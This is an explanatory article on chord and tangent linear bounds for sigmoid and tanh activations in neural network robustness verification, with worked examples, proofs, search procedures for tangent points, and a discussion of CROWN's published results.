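# Tangent and chord linear bounds for sigmoid and tanh activations

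## What is a linear bound on an activation function?

Neural network verification tries to prove statements about a network that hold for every input in a region, not just for a tested sample. Each artificial neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a curved function called the activation function. The fastest verification tools first simplify the network by replacing each curve with two straight lines, one that never runs below it and one that never runs above it. These lines are the linear bounds. Once every curve has them, fairly simple algebra can bound the output of the whole network.

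Sigmoid and tanh complicate the choice of lines because both curves bend upward to the left of zero and downward to the right.

### The verification task

Verifiers most often try to prove local robustness. A classifier computes one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. Take an input x₀ that it classifies correctly, such as an image of a handwritten 7, and let every pixel change by at most some small ε. The classifier is locally robust at x₀ if its output stays the same over that whole region. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as f_t(x) ≤ f_c(x) for every x in the region and each wrong class t, where f_c is the score of the correct class. With ten digits there are nine such inequalities, each of which means that the difference f_c(x) − f_t(x) is never negative in the region.

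Checking the inputs one by one is infeasible. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that if each pixel can take just two values, the region already contains 2⁷⁸⁴ images, or roughly 10²³⁶. If the pixels are real numbers, the region contains infinitely many images, and testing a finite sample guarantees nothing about the points in between. A deliberate search can settle the question by finding a bad input, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

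Exact solvers are slow. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that Reluplex, an early exact solver, can take several hours to verify a single example on a network with 300 neurons. Their own verifier, CROWN, instead computes a guaranteed lower bound on the smallest score difference in the region. A positive bound completes the proof, but a negative one is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive.

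### Upper and lower lines

Call the weighted sum that enters an activation function the neuron's pre-activation. It varies as the input moves about the region, and the verifier works out proven limits for it, a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The range [l, u] is the pre-activation interval. A linear relaxation of an activation function σ over that interval is a pair of lines with

a_L·z + b_L ≤ σ(z) ≤ a_U·z + b_U for every z in [l, u].

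The line on the left is the lower line and the one on the right is the upper line. A line is sound if it satisfies its half of the condition at every point in the interval, regardless of its values outside the interval.

This definition has barely changed since Zhang and colleagues used it in 2018, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) still describes linear over-approximation as the way contemporary bound-tightening algorithms handle nonlinear functions. Several lines on each side would fit the curve more closely than one, but Singh and colleagues, whose 2019 paper introduced the verifier DeepPoly, explain that the number of possible bounds would then grow exponentially. If every neuron had two lower lines, an expression with p positive coefficients would have 2^p possible lower bounds after a single step back through the network.

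### Sigmoid and tanh

| | Sigmoid, σ(x) | tanh(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) | (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x)) |
| Range | between 0 and 1 | between −1 and 1 |
| Derivative | σ(x)·(1 − σ(x)) | 1 − tanh²(x) |
| Steepest slope, at x = 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Symmetry | σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x) | tanh(−x) = −tanh(x) |

Sigmoid and tanh both increase everywhere. Their slope grows up to x = 0 and shrinks afterwards, so each curve is convex (bends upward) on the negative side and concave (bends downward) on the positive side, which is what "S-shaped" means here. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018), the paper on the verifier DeepZ, reverses the second-derivative inequality in a footnote defining S-shaped functions, and a proof in the DeepPoly paper makes the same mistake. Neither error affects the lines that the two papers draw.

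Because tanh and sigmoid are symmetric, a method for finding upper lines also gives lower lines. If s·x + t is a sound upper line for tanh on [l, u], then s·x − t is a sound lower line on the mirrored interval [−u, −l]. For sigmoid, the corresponding lower line is s·x + 1 − t.

The two functions are also the same curve at different scales. Multiply the top and bottom of the tanh formula by e^(−x), and it rearranges to

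tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1.

So a line that bounds one function can be converted into a line that bounds the other. If a·z + b bounds sigmoid on [2l, 2u], then 4a·x + 2b − 1 bounds tanh on [l, u]. Conversely, if s·x + t bounds tanh on [l, u], then (s/4)·z + (1 + t)/2 bounds sigmoid on [2l, 2u]. The conversion preserves upper and lower bounds because it multiplies only by positive numbers. For example, the upper line 0.5x + 0.27 for tanh on [−2, 1] becomes 0.125z + 0.635 for sigmoid on [−4, 2]. Anything proved about these bounds for tanh therefore carries over to sigmoid, so only one of the two functions needs to be worked out.

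### Chords, tangents and the area between lines

Nearly all the lines in use are chords or tangents. A chord is the straight line through the curve's points at l and u. A tangent touches the curve at some input d, called the tangent point, and has the same slope as the curve there. Which line is sound depends on how the curve bends over the interval.

A tangent point determines a slope, and for these functions the slope nearly determines the tangent point. Setting the derivative of tanh equal to a given slope s, with 0 < s ≤ 1, gives

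1 − tanh²(d) = s, so tanh(d) = ±√(1 − s) and d = ±artanh(√(1 − s)),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For sigmoid, with 0 < s ≤ 1/4, the same step gives σ(d) = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − s), and d = ln(σ(d) / (1 − σ(d))). Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, list both results, though their formula for tanh prints arctan where artanh belongs. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, reach the sigmoid result by another route, cosh(d) = 1/(2s) − 1, and use it to write the line's intercept directly in terms of its slope.

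There are two such points, one on each side of zero, except at the steepest slope, where they merge at zero. The positive one, where the curve is concave, gives the candidate for an upper line, and the negative one gives the candidate for a lower line.

For tanh on [−2, 1] and a slope of 0.5, the curve has that slope at the points d where tanh(d) = ±0.7071, so d = ±0.8814. The tangent at +0.8814 has the intercept 0.7071 − 0.5 × 0.8814 = 0.2664, and rounding that up to 0.27 gives the candidate upper bound 0.5x + 0.27. Sampling can't prove that this bound is sound on the whole interval, but Zhong and colleagues proved that checking at most four points is enough for an S-shaped function: the two ends of the interval, and whichever of the two points with the line's slope fall inside it. The gap between the line and the curve can only reach its smallest value at one of these points.

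| x | 0.5x + 0.27 | tanh(x) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.730 | −0.964 |
| −0.8814 | −0.171 | −0.707 |
| 0.8814 | 0.711 | 0.707 |
| 1 | 0.770 | 0.762 |

The line is above the curve in every row, so it is sound. By the same check, 0.5x − 0.27 is a sound lower line on [−2, 1].

Most methods compare pairs of lines by the area between them over [l, u], which is the integral of the upper line minus the lower line. The gap between two straight lines changes linearly, so the area equals the width of the interval times the gap at its midpoint. For 0.5x + 0.27 and 0.5x − 0.27, the area is 3 × 0.54 = 1.62. Kern and colleagues list several verifiers that choose their lines by minimising this area, but warn that the smallest area at each neuron may not give the best bound on the network's output.

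### Backward substitution

Suppose a small network takes two inputs, a in [−1.9, 0.9] and b in [−0.1, 0.1]. It computes x₁ = a + b and x₂ = a − b, then outputs y = 2·tanh(x₁) − tanh(x₂). The pre-activations x₁ and x₂ therefore both lie in [−2, 1]. We want to find the lowest value y can take.

The crude bound takes the worst case of each term separately, which gives 2·tanh(−2) − tanh(1) = −2.69. But x₁ and x₂ differ by at most 0.2, so they can't be at opposite ends of their intervals. Backward substitution takes this into account. It replaces each activation with a linear bound, then replaces the pre-activations with what the previous layer computes, and repeats this until only the inputs remain.

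The sign of each weight decides which line to use. The term 2·tanh(x₁) has a positive weight, so a lower bound on y needs a lower bound on tanh(x₁), and the lower line goes in. The term −tanh(x₂) has a negative weight. It is smallest when tanh(x₂) is largest, so the upper line goes in. With the pair of lines just found:

y ≥ 2·(0.5x₁ − 0.27) − (0.5x₂ + 0.27) = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.81.

Putting in x₁ = a + b and x₂ = a − b leaves

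y ≥ 0.5a + 1.5b − 0.81.

A linear function over a box is easy to minimise, since each input takes its lowest value if its coefficient is positive and its highest value if its coefficient is negative. Here the minimum is at a = −1.9 and b = −0.1, which gives y ≥ −1.91. The true minimum of y is −0.98, at the same corner. An upper bound on y uses the upper line wherever this bound used the lower one, and vice versa.

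In a deep network, the verifier repeats the same two steps for every layer, and the coefficients that determine the choice of line are products of the weights and slopes passed on the way back. The verifier gets the intervals [l, u] by first running the whole procedure on each earlier layer, so the running time grows with the square of the number of layers. In 2020, Xu, Shi and colleagues proved in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* that the result is sound for any network that can be drawn as a loop-free graph of operations, as long as the bounds on each operation are sound.

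Keeping track of shared inputs can determine whether a robustness proof succeeds. The DeepPoly paper gives an example with a small network of ReLU neurons (the function max(0, x)) and two output scores. Taken separately, the scores range over [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], which overlap, so the ranges don't prove which score is higher. Substituting the difference of the scores back to the inputs shows that the first is always at least 1 higher than the second, which proves the network robust.

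### Parallel lines and free slopes

The two lines used so far for tanh are parallel, and some verifiers require this. DeepZ, for example, represents sets of values as zonotopes. Each neuron's value is a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, each of which can take any value in [−1, 1], and neurons that depend on the same inputs share symbols. When a value x passes through a curve, Singh and colleagues write the result as λ·x + μ₁ + μ₂·ε, where ε is a new noise symbol. As ε varies from −1 to 1, the line λ·x + μ₁ shifts up and down by as much as μ₂ and sweeps out a parallelogram over [l, u]. The upper and lower lines must therefore both have slope λ.

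DeepPoly and CROWN keep the two lines as separate inequalities, and their slopes may differ. In the example this helps. A slope of 0.36 has its negative tangent point where tanh(d) = −0.8, which gives the sound lower line 0.36x − 0.41. Keep 0.5x + 0.27 as the upper line, and the substitution becomes

y ≥ 0.72x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 1.09 = 0.22a + 1.22b − 1.09 ≥ −1.63.

No parallel pair gives a bound better than about −1.88 here. The new pair does, although it encloses a larger area than the parallel one (1.83 against 1.62), so Kern and colleagues' warning applies even to a network with two neurons. Allowing different slopes does give up an advantage of zonotopes, whose shared symbols carry the dependencies between neurons forward through the network without a pass back to the inputs.

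### Loose lines and unsound lines

A loose line can prevent the verifier from proving a property that is true. Suppose the margin of the right class over a wrong one is y + 1.2. The margin never falls below 0.22, so the network is robust, but with a lower bound of −1.63 on y, the verifier can only prove that the margin is at least −0.43. This happens often in practice. On one image classifier with GELU activations (a smooth function common in language models), Kern and colleagues' attacks found no counterexample for 92 of 100 images, but their best lines proved robustness for only 75. The other 17 remain undecided. Better lines might prove robustness for some of them, and a better attack might find counterexamples for others.

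An unsound line is worse. The tangent to tanh at zero is the line x itself. It lies above the curve for positive x, so someone who checked only that side might accept it as an upper line, but at −2 it stands at −2 and the curve at −0.96. Use it for tanh(x₂), with the perfectly sound 0.5x₁ − 0.27 as the lower line for tanh(x₁), and the substitution gives

y ≥ x₁ − x₂ − 0.54 = 2b − 0.54 ≥ −0.74.

Now let the margin be y + 0.8. The calculation gives a lower bound of 0.06 everywhere, so the verifier declares the network robust. But at a = −1.9 and b = −0.1 the true margin is −0.18, and the classifier gives the wrong answer. The output doesn't reveal the mistake, because the false bound looks just like a tight one. A single invalid line is enough to cause this error, and a line can be invalid even when the geometry is right. Singh and colleagues warn in the DeepPoly paper that verifiers that ignore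 floating-point rounding can miss real violations in the same way.

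## Which line bounds an S-shaped curve on a given interval?

A verifier bounds thousands of neurons, each on its own interval, so it needs a rule that produces a sound pair of lines for any interval. Zhang and colleagues built such a rule into CROWN. It sorts neurons by the signs of l and u, because those signs determine how the curve bends over the interval.

| Interval | Shape of the curve | Upper line | Lower line |
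|---|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | concave | any tangent in [l, u] | chord |
| u ≤ 0 | convex | chord | any tangent in [l, u] |
| l < 0 < u | convex, then concave | chord or tangent | chord or tangent |

The first two rows are easy to prove. For the third, we have to test whether to use the chord or the tangent, and sometimes solve an equation numerically.

In what follows, f is either tanh or sigmoid, f′ is its slope, and m is the slope of the chord:

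m = (f(u) − f(l)) / (u − l).

This is also the average of f′ over the interval, which several of the proofs use.

### Intervals on one side of zero

Suppose l ≥ 0. The curve is concave here, so f′ decreases from l to u.

The tangent at any point d in the interval is a sound upper line. The gap between them, the tangent minus the curve, is zero at d. Its derivative is f′(d) − f′(x), which is negative to the left of d and positive to the right. The gap therefore shrinks to zero at d and then grows, so it is never negative.

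The curve minus the chord is zero at both ends of the interval and changes at the rate f′(x) − m, where m is the chord's slope. Because f′ is decreasing and m is its average over the interval, f′ starts above m and ends below it. The difference therefore rises from zero and then falls back to zero, so the chord is a sound lower bound.

If u ≤ 0, then f′ increases over the interval and every inequality reverses, so the tangent is the lower bound and the chord is the upper bound.

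For tanh on [0, 1], the chord 0.762x is a lower bound, and the tangent at 0.5, which has slope 0.786, is an upper bound. The area between the two lines is 0.08. On [−2, 0], the chord is an upper bound and the tangent at −1 is a lower bound, with an area of 0.56 between them.

The curve is convex on the negative side, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as concave in both single-sign cases. The lines they assign on the negative side, a chord above and a tangent below, are the right ones for a convex curve, so the mistake affects only the wording.

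### When the chord works on a crossing interval

On a crossing interval, neither argument covers the whole range. The chord may still be sound on one side, and comparing two slopes settles whether it is:

- The chord is a sound upper line exactly when m ≤ f′(u).
- The chord is a sound lower line exactly when m ≤ f′(l).

To prove the first claim, let g be the chord minus the curve. Then g(l) = g(u) = 0 and g′(x) = m − f′(x).

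If the chord's slope m is greater than f′(u), the curve's slope at the right endpoint u, then the chord drops below the curve immediately to the left of u. The chord is therefore not a sound upper bound.

If m ≤ f′(u), then g ≥ 0 on the whole interval. On [0, u], the slope f′ decreases, so it is at least f′(u) and therefore at least m, which means g never increases there. Since g(u) = 0, g ≥ 0 on [0, u], and in particular g(0) ≥ 0. On [l, 0], the curve is convex, so g, a straight line minus a convex function, is concave. A concave function that is nonnegative at both ends of an interval is nonnegative in between, so g(l) = 0 and g(0) ≥ 0 give g ≥ 0 on [l, 0] as well.

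The second claim has the same proof with the two halves exchanged.

The two conditions can't both hold, because m exceeds at least one of f′(l) and f′(u). On a crossing interval f′ rises until x = 0 and then falls, so its smallest value is at an endpoint, and m, the average of f′, is larger than that value. Tanh and sigmoid also have the same slope at x and −x, so the slope is smaller at the endpoint further from zero. The chord can therefore be an upper line only if u is closer to zero than l, and a lower line only if l is closer. On a symmetric interval such as [−1, 1], the chord is neither an upper nor a lower line.

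Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019), in *Fastened CROWN*, express the same test as a picture. Draw the tangent at u and extend it left to l. If it arrives at or above the curve, the upper line can be a tangent. If it arrives below the curve, the upper line has to be the chord. In symbols, the condition for a tangent is

f(u) + f′(u)·(l − u) ≥ f(l),

which rearranges to m ≥ f′(u). When the two slopes are equal, the tangent at u and the chord are the same line.

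### The endpoint tangent

Now suppose the chord fails as an upper line. Keep the line attached to the curve's left-hand point and steepen it until it just clears the curve. It then touches the curve at some point d on the positive side. The line passes through the curve at l and at d, and it has the curve's slope at d, so

(f(d) − f(l)) / (d − l) = f′(d).

The solution is d*, and the line is the endpoint tangent.

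To show that there is exactly one solution, define

h(d) = f′(d)·(d − l) − (f(d) − f(l)).

The value h(d) is how far the tangent at d lies below the curve at l. If it is positive, the tangent can't be an upper line. For example, the tangent to tanh at zero, which gave the false robustness proof earlier, has h(0) = 2 − 0.964 = 1.036 when l = −2.

The proof follows h as d moves to the right:

1. At d = 0, h is positive. The slope at zero is the steepest on the curve, so a line with that slope drops further between 0 and l than the curve does.
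2. For d > 0, h decreases steadily. Differentiating gives h′(d) = f″(d)·(d − l), where f″ is the second derivative, and f″ is negative on the positive side.
3. For large d, h is negative. The tangent there is almost horizontal and close to the curve's upper limit, well above f(l).

So h crosses zero exactly once for d > 0. There is no solution between l and 0, because h is zero at d = l and increases over that interval, where f″ is positive.

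The line is a sound upper bound. To the right of zero, it is tangent to a concave curve, so it lies on or above the curve. Between l and 0, the line minus the curve is a concave function that is zero at l and nonnegative at 0, so it is nonnegative throughout that interval.

This argument does not use u, so the endpoint tangent from l is sound at every point to the right of l. The tangent point d* depends only on l, so tangent points can later be stored in a table. The value of u only determines whether the line touches the curve inside the interval. Since h(u) = (u − l)·(f′(u) − m), the test m ≤ f′(u) is equivalent to u ≤ d*. Zhang and colleagues use the second form. In their footnotes, they tell the user to solve for d first and switch to the chord if d is at or beyond u. The slope test gives the same answer and avoids solving the equation when the chord is the right choice.

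The slope of the line joining the curve's points at l and x rises until x = d* and falls afterwards. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) plots this slope against x for l = −2 and marks the peak. An upper line through the left-hand point must be at least as steep as all of these connecting lines, so the best one has the largest slope that occurs within the interval. That is the slope at x = d* if d* ≤ u, and otherwise the slope of the chord from l to u.

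Symmetrically, the lower line passes through the curve at u and is tangent to it on the negative side, unless the tangent point would be at or to the left of l, in which case the chord is the lower bound. Because the chord can't be both an upper and a lower bound, at least one of the two endpoint tangents touches the curve inside the interval. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of verification methods, states this for tanh without proof.

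The tangent at any d between d* and u has h(d) ≤ 0, so it is also a sound upper line. The endpoint tangent is the limiting case of this family. Lyu and colleagues list exactly this range, and Chevalier and colleagues limit the slope of their adjustable lines to at most that of the endpoint tangent. Choosing a point within the range is a separate problem.

### Why there is no formula for d*

The equation for d* contains d in two incompatible places. For tanh, put w = 2d − l. The equation then simplifies to

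sinh(w) = sinh(l) + (w − l)·cosh(l),

where sinh(w) = (e^w − e^(−w))/2 and cosh(l) = (e^l + e^(−l))/2. On the left, w appears inside exponentials. On the right, it appears in a plain linear term. A logarithm can undo the exponentials and ordinary algebra can undo the linear term, but no finite combination of the two isolates w. Kepler's equation for the position of a planet has the same structure, with a sine in place of sinh, and astronomers solve it numerically too.

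Sigmoid is a rescaled tanh, so it has the same difficulty. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) gives the sigmoid equation as σ(t)(1 − σ(t)) = (σ(t) − σ(l)) / (t − l), to be solved by Newton's method or a binary search. Zhang and colleagues use a binary search.

### The lines for tanh on [−2, 1]

The endpoint slopes are f′(−2) = 0.071 and f′(1) = 0.420, and the chord has slope

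m = (0.762 + 0.964) / 3 = 0.575.

This is larger than both endpoint slopes, so the chord is unsound on both sides and both lines have to be tangents.

The upper line starts from the curve's point at −2. Solving the equation gives its tangent point, d* ≈ 0.770, where the slope is 0.582. The lower line starts from the curve's point at 1 and touches the curve at d* ≈ −0.458, with slope 0.816. The upper line is 0.582x + 0.200 and the lower line is 0.816x − 0.055, with the intercepts rounded outwards to keep the bounds sound. The table uses the unrounded lines.

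| x | Lower line | tanh(x) | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.687 | −0.964 | −0.964 |
| −0.458 | −0.429 | −0.429 | −0.067 |
| 0.770 | 0.574 | 0.647 | 0.647 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.781 |

The area between the lines is the interval's width times their gap at the midpoint, or 3 × 0.371 ≈ 1.11, compared with 1.62 for the parallel pair 0.5x ± 0.27.

The upper line stays close to the curve at both ends, but the lower line drops to about −1.69 at x = −2. Tanh never goes below −1, so the lower line is a worse bound there than the constant −1, which holds on any interval. The lower line needs a steep slope to meet the curve at x = 1 and still stay below its bend near x = −0.458, and it keeps that slope all the way to x = −2.

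This matters in the two-neuron network y = 2·tanh(x₁) − tanh(x₂). Substituting the new lines gives

y ≥ 1.632x₁ − 0.582x₂ − 0.31 = 1.05a + 2.214b − 0.31 ≥ −2.53.

The parallel pair gave −1.91, and bounding the two terms separately gave −2.69. So the pair with the smaller area gives a much worse bound than the parallel pair and barely improves on bounding the terms separately. The minimum is at x₁ = −2, where the lower line is loosest, and the weight of 2 doubles the error. The same line would be almost exact in a network whose minimum was near x₁ = 1.

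Shortening the interval to [−2, 0.5] makes the chord the upper line. Its slope is now 0.570, below the curve's slope at the right-hand end, f′(0.5) = 0.786, so it passes the test. The endpoint tangent from −2 would still be sound, but it touches the curve at 0.770, outside the interval, and is 0.028 higher than the chord at x = 0.5. The lower line still has to be a tangent, and it touches the curve at about −0.244 with slope 0.943.

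With the left end fixed at −2, the choice of lines depends on u as follows.

| Right end u | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 < u ≤ 0.770 | chord | endpoint tangent |
| 0.770 < u < 25.8 | endpoint tangent | endpoint tangent |
| u ≥ 25.8 | endpoint tangent | chord |

The last row starts so far out because the chord's slope has to fall to f′(−2) = 0.071. The curve climbs by less than 2 from x = −2, so the slope gets that low only once the interval is almost 28 wide.

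### One line compared with the exact envelope

Optimisation researchers used this tangent before neural network verifiers did. They used it to find the concave envelope of a curve, which is the lowest concave function that never goes below the curve, and the matching convex envelope underneath. Together the two envelopes bound the smallest convex region containing the curve.

*Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints* (2014) constructs the convex envelope for any function that is convex up to some point and concave after it. *Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded* (Schweidtmann and Mitsos, early 2018) derived the convex and concave envelopes for tanh before CROWN was published. Schweidtmann and Mitsos wanted to find provably optimal operating conditions for chemical processes modeled by neural networks. They compared the envelopes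 with a common workaround, which writes tanh in terms of exponentials and relaxes the formula piece by piece. All four equivalent formulas they tried gave considerably looser bounds, and the solver ran significantly faster with the envelopes on their first test problem.

When the chord is not a valid upper line, the concave envelope follows the endpoint tangent from l to d* and then the curve from d* to u. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) proves this for sigmoid by showing that no concave upper bound can be lower on either piece. CROWN's upper line is the same tangent extended to u.

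For tanh on [−2, 1], that extension increases the enclosed area from 0.70 with the envelopes to 1.11 with the two lines. Almost all of the increase is below the curve between −2 and −0.458, where the envelope follows the curve but the straight line continues below it. On the upper side, the extension adds less than 0.002.

A verifier that uses backward substitution can't use the curved piece, because the method requires every bound to be linear. Optimisation solvers don't have that restriction. *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks* (2024) gives a recursive formula for the concave envelope of a whole neuron, rather than just its activation function, in terms of the neuron's n inputs. Its term for d* is "tie point", and in the worst case the formula needs a one-dimensional envelope on n different intervals.

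### CROWN's results on S-shaped networks

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on image classifiers with tanh, sigmoid and arctan activations. Arctan is also convex below zero and concave above it, so the same rule applies. They compared these with ReLU networks. For ReLU, CROWN instead uses the chord as the upper line and either 0 or x as the lower line, whichever leaves less area between the two lines.

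They measured the certified radius, the largest ε for which CROWN can prove that no perturbation of size ε changes the prediction from the correct class to a chosen wrong one. They found it by binary search. For each trial ε, CROWN recomputes every interval and line, then checks whether the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on the wrong class's score. If it is, the search raises ε. Otherwise, it lowers ε.

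The table gives average radii for randomly chosen wrong classes, with the average time per image on a single processor thread in brackets. Each norm measures the size of a perturbation. ℓ∞ is the largest change to any one pixel, ℓ₂ is the Euclidean distance, and ℓ₁ is the sum of the absolute changes. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Network | Norm | ReLU | tanh | sigmoid | arctan |
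|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 neurons | ℓ∞ | 0.0258 (1.4 s) | 0.0118 (1.8 s) | 0.0212 (1.8 s) | 0.0136 (1.8 s) |
| | ℓ₂ | 0.508 (1.3 s) | 0.273 (1.8 s) | 0.445 (1.6 s) | 0.303 (1.8 s) |
| | ℓ₁ | 3.00 (1.3 s) | 2.48 (1.6 s) | 2.94 (1.7 s) | 2.33 (1.7 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 neurons | ℓ∞ | 0.00114 (49 s) | 0.00055 (60 s) | – | 0.00055 (58 s) |
| | ℓ₂ | 0.05245 (72 s) | 0.02538 (84 s) | – | 0.02515 (83 s) |
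| | ℓ₁ | 0.912 (72 s) | 0.441 (90 s) | – | 0.462 (84 s) |

They left out sigmoid on CIFAR-10 because those networks were much less accurate than the others.

The run times show that searching for tangent points is practical. A network with over 12,000 neurons takes 1 to 1.5 minutes per image. Zhang and colleagues put the extra run time over ReLU at about 20%. Their CIFAR-10 times are consistent with this, at 16% to 25% longer, but their MNIST times are 28% to 40% longer.

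The MNIST rows also conflict with the paper's appendix, which lists the same tanh, sigmoid and arctan results under four-layer networks instead of three-layer ones. If the appendix is right, the table compares a three-layer ReLU network with four-layer tanh, sigmoid and arctan networks, and deeper networks tend to have smaller certified radii. The timings suggest that the appendix is mislabeled. The appendix gives about 0.3 seconds for a "three-layer" tanh network, but a three-layer ReLU network takes about 1.3 seconds, and there is no reason for tanh to be four times faster.

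Each column of the table is a different network with its own weights, so the table can't be used to rank the lines or to conclude that tanh's are about twice as loose as ReLU's. Zhang and colleagues took the ReLU networks from earlier work and trained the others themselves, adjusting the training settings until the accuracy was similar. Two networks with the same accuracy can still differ in how far an input is from the nearest misclassified one. A small certified radius may therefore come from loose lines or from a fragile network, and the paper reports no attacks on the S-shaped networks that would help to distinguish the two.

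The tanh and sigmoid columns show the problem most clearly. Because tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1, rescaling a tanh network's weights and adjusting its biases turns it into a sigmoid network that computes exactly the same function. Chords and endpoint tangents convert in the same way, as do free tangents if their tangent points are rescaled to match. CROWN would then certify the same radius for both networks. So the near-twofold gap between 0.0118 and 0.0212 on MNIST comes from the weights that training produced, not from one function being harder to bound.

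Lyu and colleagues isolated the effect of the lines by keeping each network fixed and tuning the tangent points separately for each bound. On CIFAR-10 sigmoid networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, this raised the average ℓ∞ radius from 0.0069 to 0.0082 with four layers (18%) and from 0.0024 to 0.0033 with eight (38%). On a twelve-layer sigmoid network with 20 neurons per layer, trained to diagnose faults in electric motors, the average radius rose from 0.078 to 0.151. The corresponding gains on CIFAR-10 ReLU networks with four to eight layers were between 1% and 9%.

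The weights stayed the same, so these gains come from the lines. CROWN's fixed choice of lines therefore makes the bounds much looser than necessary in deep sigmoid networks. Lyu and colleagues tuned the tangents on both one-sided and crossing intervals, so it is unclear from the totals how much each kind contributes. The gains are also only a minimum estimate of the looseness, because the tuning may miss the best lines, and even the best lines may give a smaller radius than the true one.

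## How are tangent points found and stored in a table?

No formula gives the endpoint tangent's tangent point d*, so a verifier has to approximate it. An error to one side of d* makes the line slightly looser at the endpoint than necessary, but an error to the other side makes the line cut through the curve, so the bound is unsound. Any search for d*, and any table that stores the results, therefore has to keep the approximation on the sound side.

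The examples here use the lower line on a crossing interval. This line meets the curve at u and is tangent to it at a negative point d*. The upper line is its mirror image.

### Bisection

Take a candidate tangent point d below zero, draw the tangent there and follow it right to u. Call d safe if the tangent arrives at or below the curve:

f(d) + f′(d)·(u − d) ≤ f(u).

This inequality alone ensures that the tangent lies on or below the curve at every x up to u, for any l. The proof mirrors the earlier one for upper lines.

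The safe points are exactly d* and everything to its left, and points between d* and 0 are unsafe. Bisection traps d* between a safe point L and an unsafe point R, then keeps halving the distance between them:

1. Set L = −1 and R = 0. The tangent at 0 is the steepest one and runs above the curve at every positive u, so R is unsafe.
2. While L is unsafe, move R to L and double L.
3. Test the midpoint M = (L + R)/2. If M is safe, set L = M. Otherwise, set R = M.
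4. Repeat step 3 until L and R are close enough, then return L.

Step 2 always ends, because a tangent far to the left is nearly flat and close to the curve's lower limit, well below f(u). For tanh, it rarely needs to double L. The point −1 is safe for every u up to about 3.18, and even at u = 500 the tangent point is −3.46, so L doubles twice.

Here is the search for tanh with u = 1, where the curve's height is 0.762.

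| Test point d | Height of its tangent at x = 1 | Result | L and R afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.078 | safe | −1 and 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.718 | safe | −0.5 and 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.930 | unsafe | −0.5 and −0.25 |
| −0.375 | 0.840 | unsafe | −0.5 and −0.375 |
| −0.4375 | 0.782 | unsafe | −0.5 and −0.4375 |
| −0.46875 | 0.751 | safe | −0.46875 and −0.4375 |

If the search stops here and returns L, the line passes 0.011 below the curve at x = 1. The line is sound but slightly less tight.

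A general-purpose root finder might return the midpoint instead, since it is the better estimate of d*. Here the midpoint is −0.453, and its tangent reaches 0.767 at x = 1, above the curve. The midpoint is unsafe whenever d* lies in the left half of the remaining gap, as it does here. More halvings reduce the overshoot but don't rule it out.

Returning L barely loosens the bound once L and R are close together. At u = 1, the line lies below the curve at the endpoint by about the distance between L and R, so 20 halvings bring this gap under a millionth.

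### Newton's method from the safe side

For tanh there is a faster search that also stays on the safe side. The equation for d* can take the form G(w) = 0, where

G(w) = sinh(w) − (w + u)·cosh(u) + sinh(u) and w = u + 2|d*|.

Newton's method starts from a guess for w, follows the tangent of G to where it crosses zero, and uses that point as the next guess. To the right of w = u, G is increasing and convex. A convex function lies on or above its tangents, so G is at least zero where the tangent crosses zero. The new guess is therefore at or beyond the solution, which puts the tangent point at or to the left of d*.

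With u = 1 and a first guess of d = −1, the successive tangent points are −0.7055, −0.5289, −0.4658, −0.4584 and −0.4583. All of them are safe, and the fifth agrees with d* to four decimal places. Bisection would need about 14 halvings for similar accuracy.

The guarantee depends on this form of the equation. Newton's method on the original slope equation lacks it, because that function is convex in some places and concave in others, so a step can land on the unsafe side. Bisection is slower, but it needs only f and f′, so the same code also works for arctan.

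### When a table saves work

The published code for CROWN (Zhang, 2018) computes the lines in *bound_crown.py* while the verifier runs. It sorts each layer's neurons into three classes by sign and, in each class, calls one routine for the upper line and another for the lower line. For S-shaped functions, these routines take the ends of the interval, the activation function and its derivative. The code keeps the slopes and intercepts from earlier layers, so it computes each neuron's lines only once.

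The search for tangent points takes much less computation than backward substitution. Halving the search interval 30 times for each of two lines per neuron takes 720,000 tests in a network of 12,000 neurons. Backward substitution through layers of 2,048 neurons needs many products of two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, each of which takes 8.6 billion multiplications.

A table is more useful when a verifier computes bounds repeatedly on changing intervals. auto_LiRPA (2020), a library built on PyTorch, does this when it computes linear bounds for α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the VNN-COMP verification competition in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Since July 2021, the library has also been able to optimise the lines for sigmoid and tanh, which requires bounding the same network repeatedly with slightly different lines.

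A verifier doesn't always need new tangent points when it repeats the calculation, because d* changes only when the interval's endpoint does. By default, auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* restrict the optimisation to the last layer's bounds, so the earlier layers' intervals stay fixed and the verifier can search for each d* once and reuse it. If the user turns that setting off, the intervals can change at every iteration, and the tangent points change with them.

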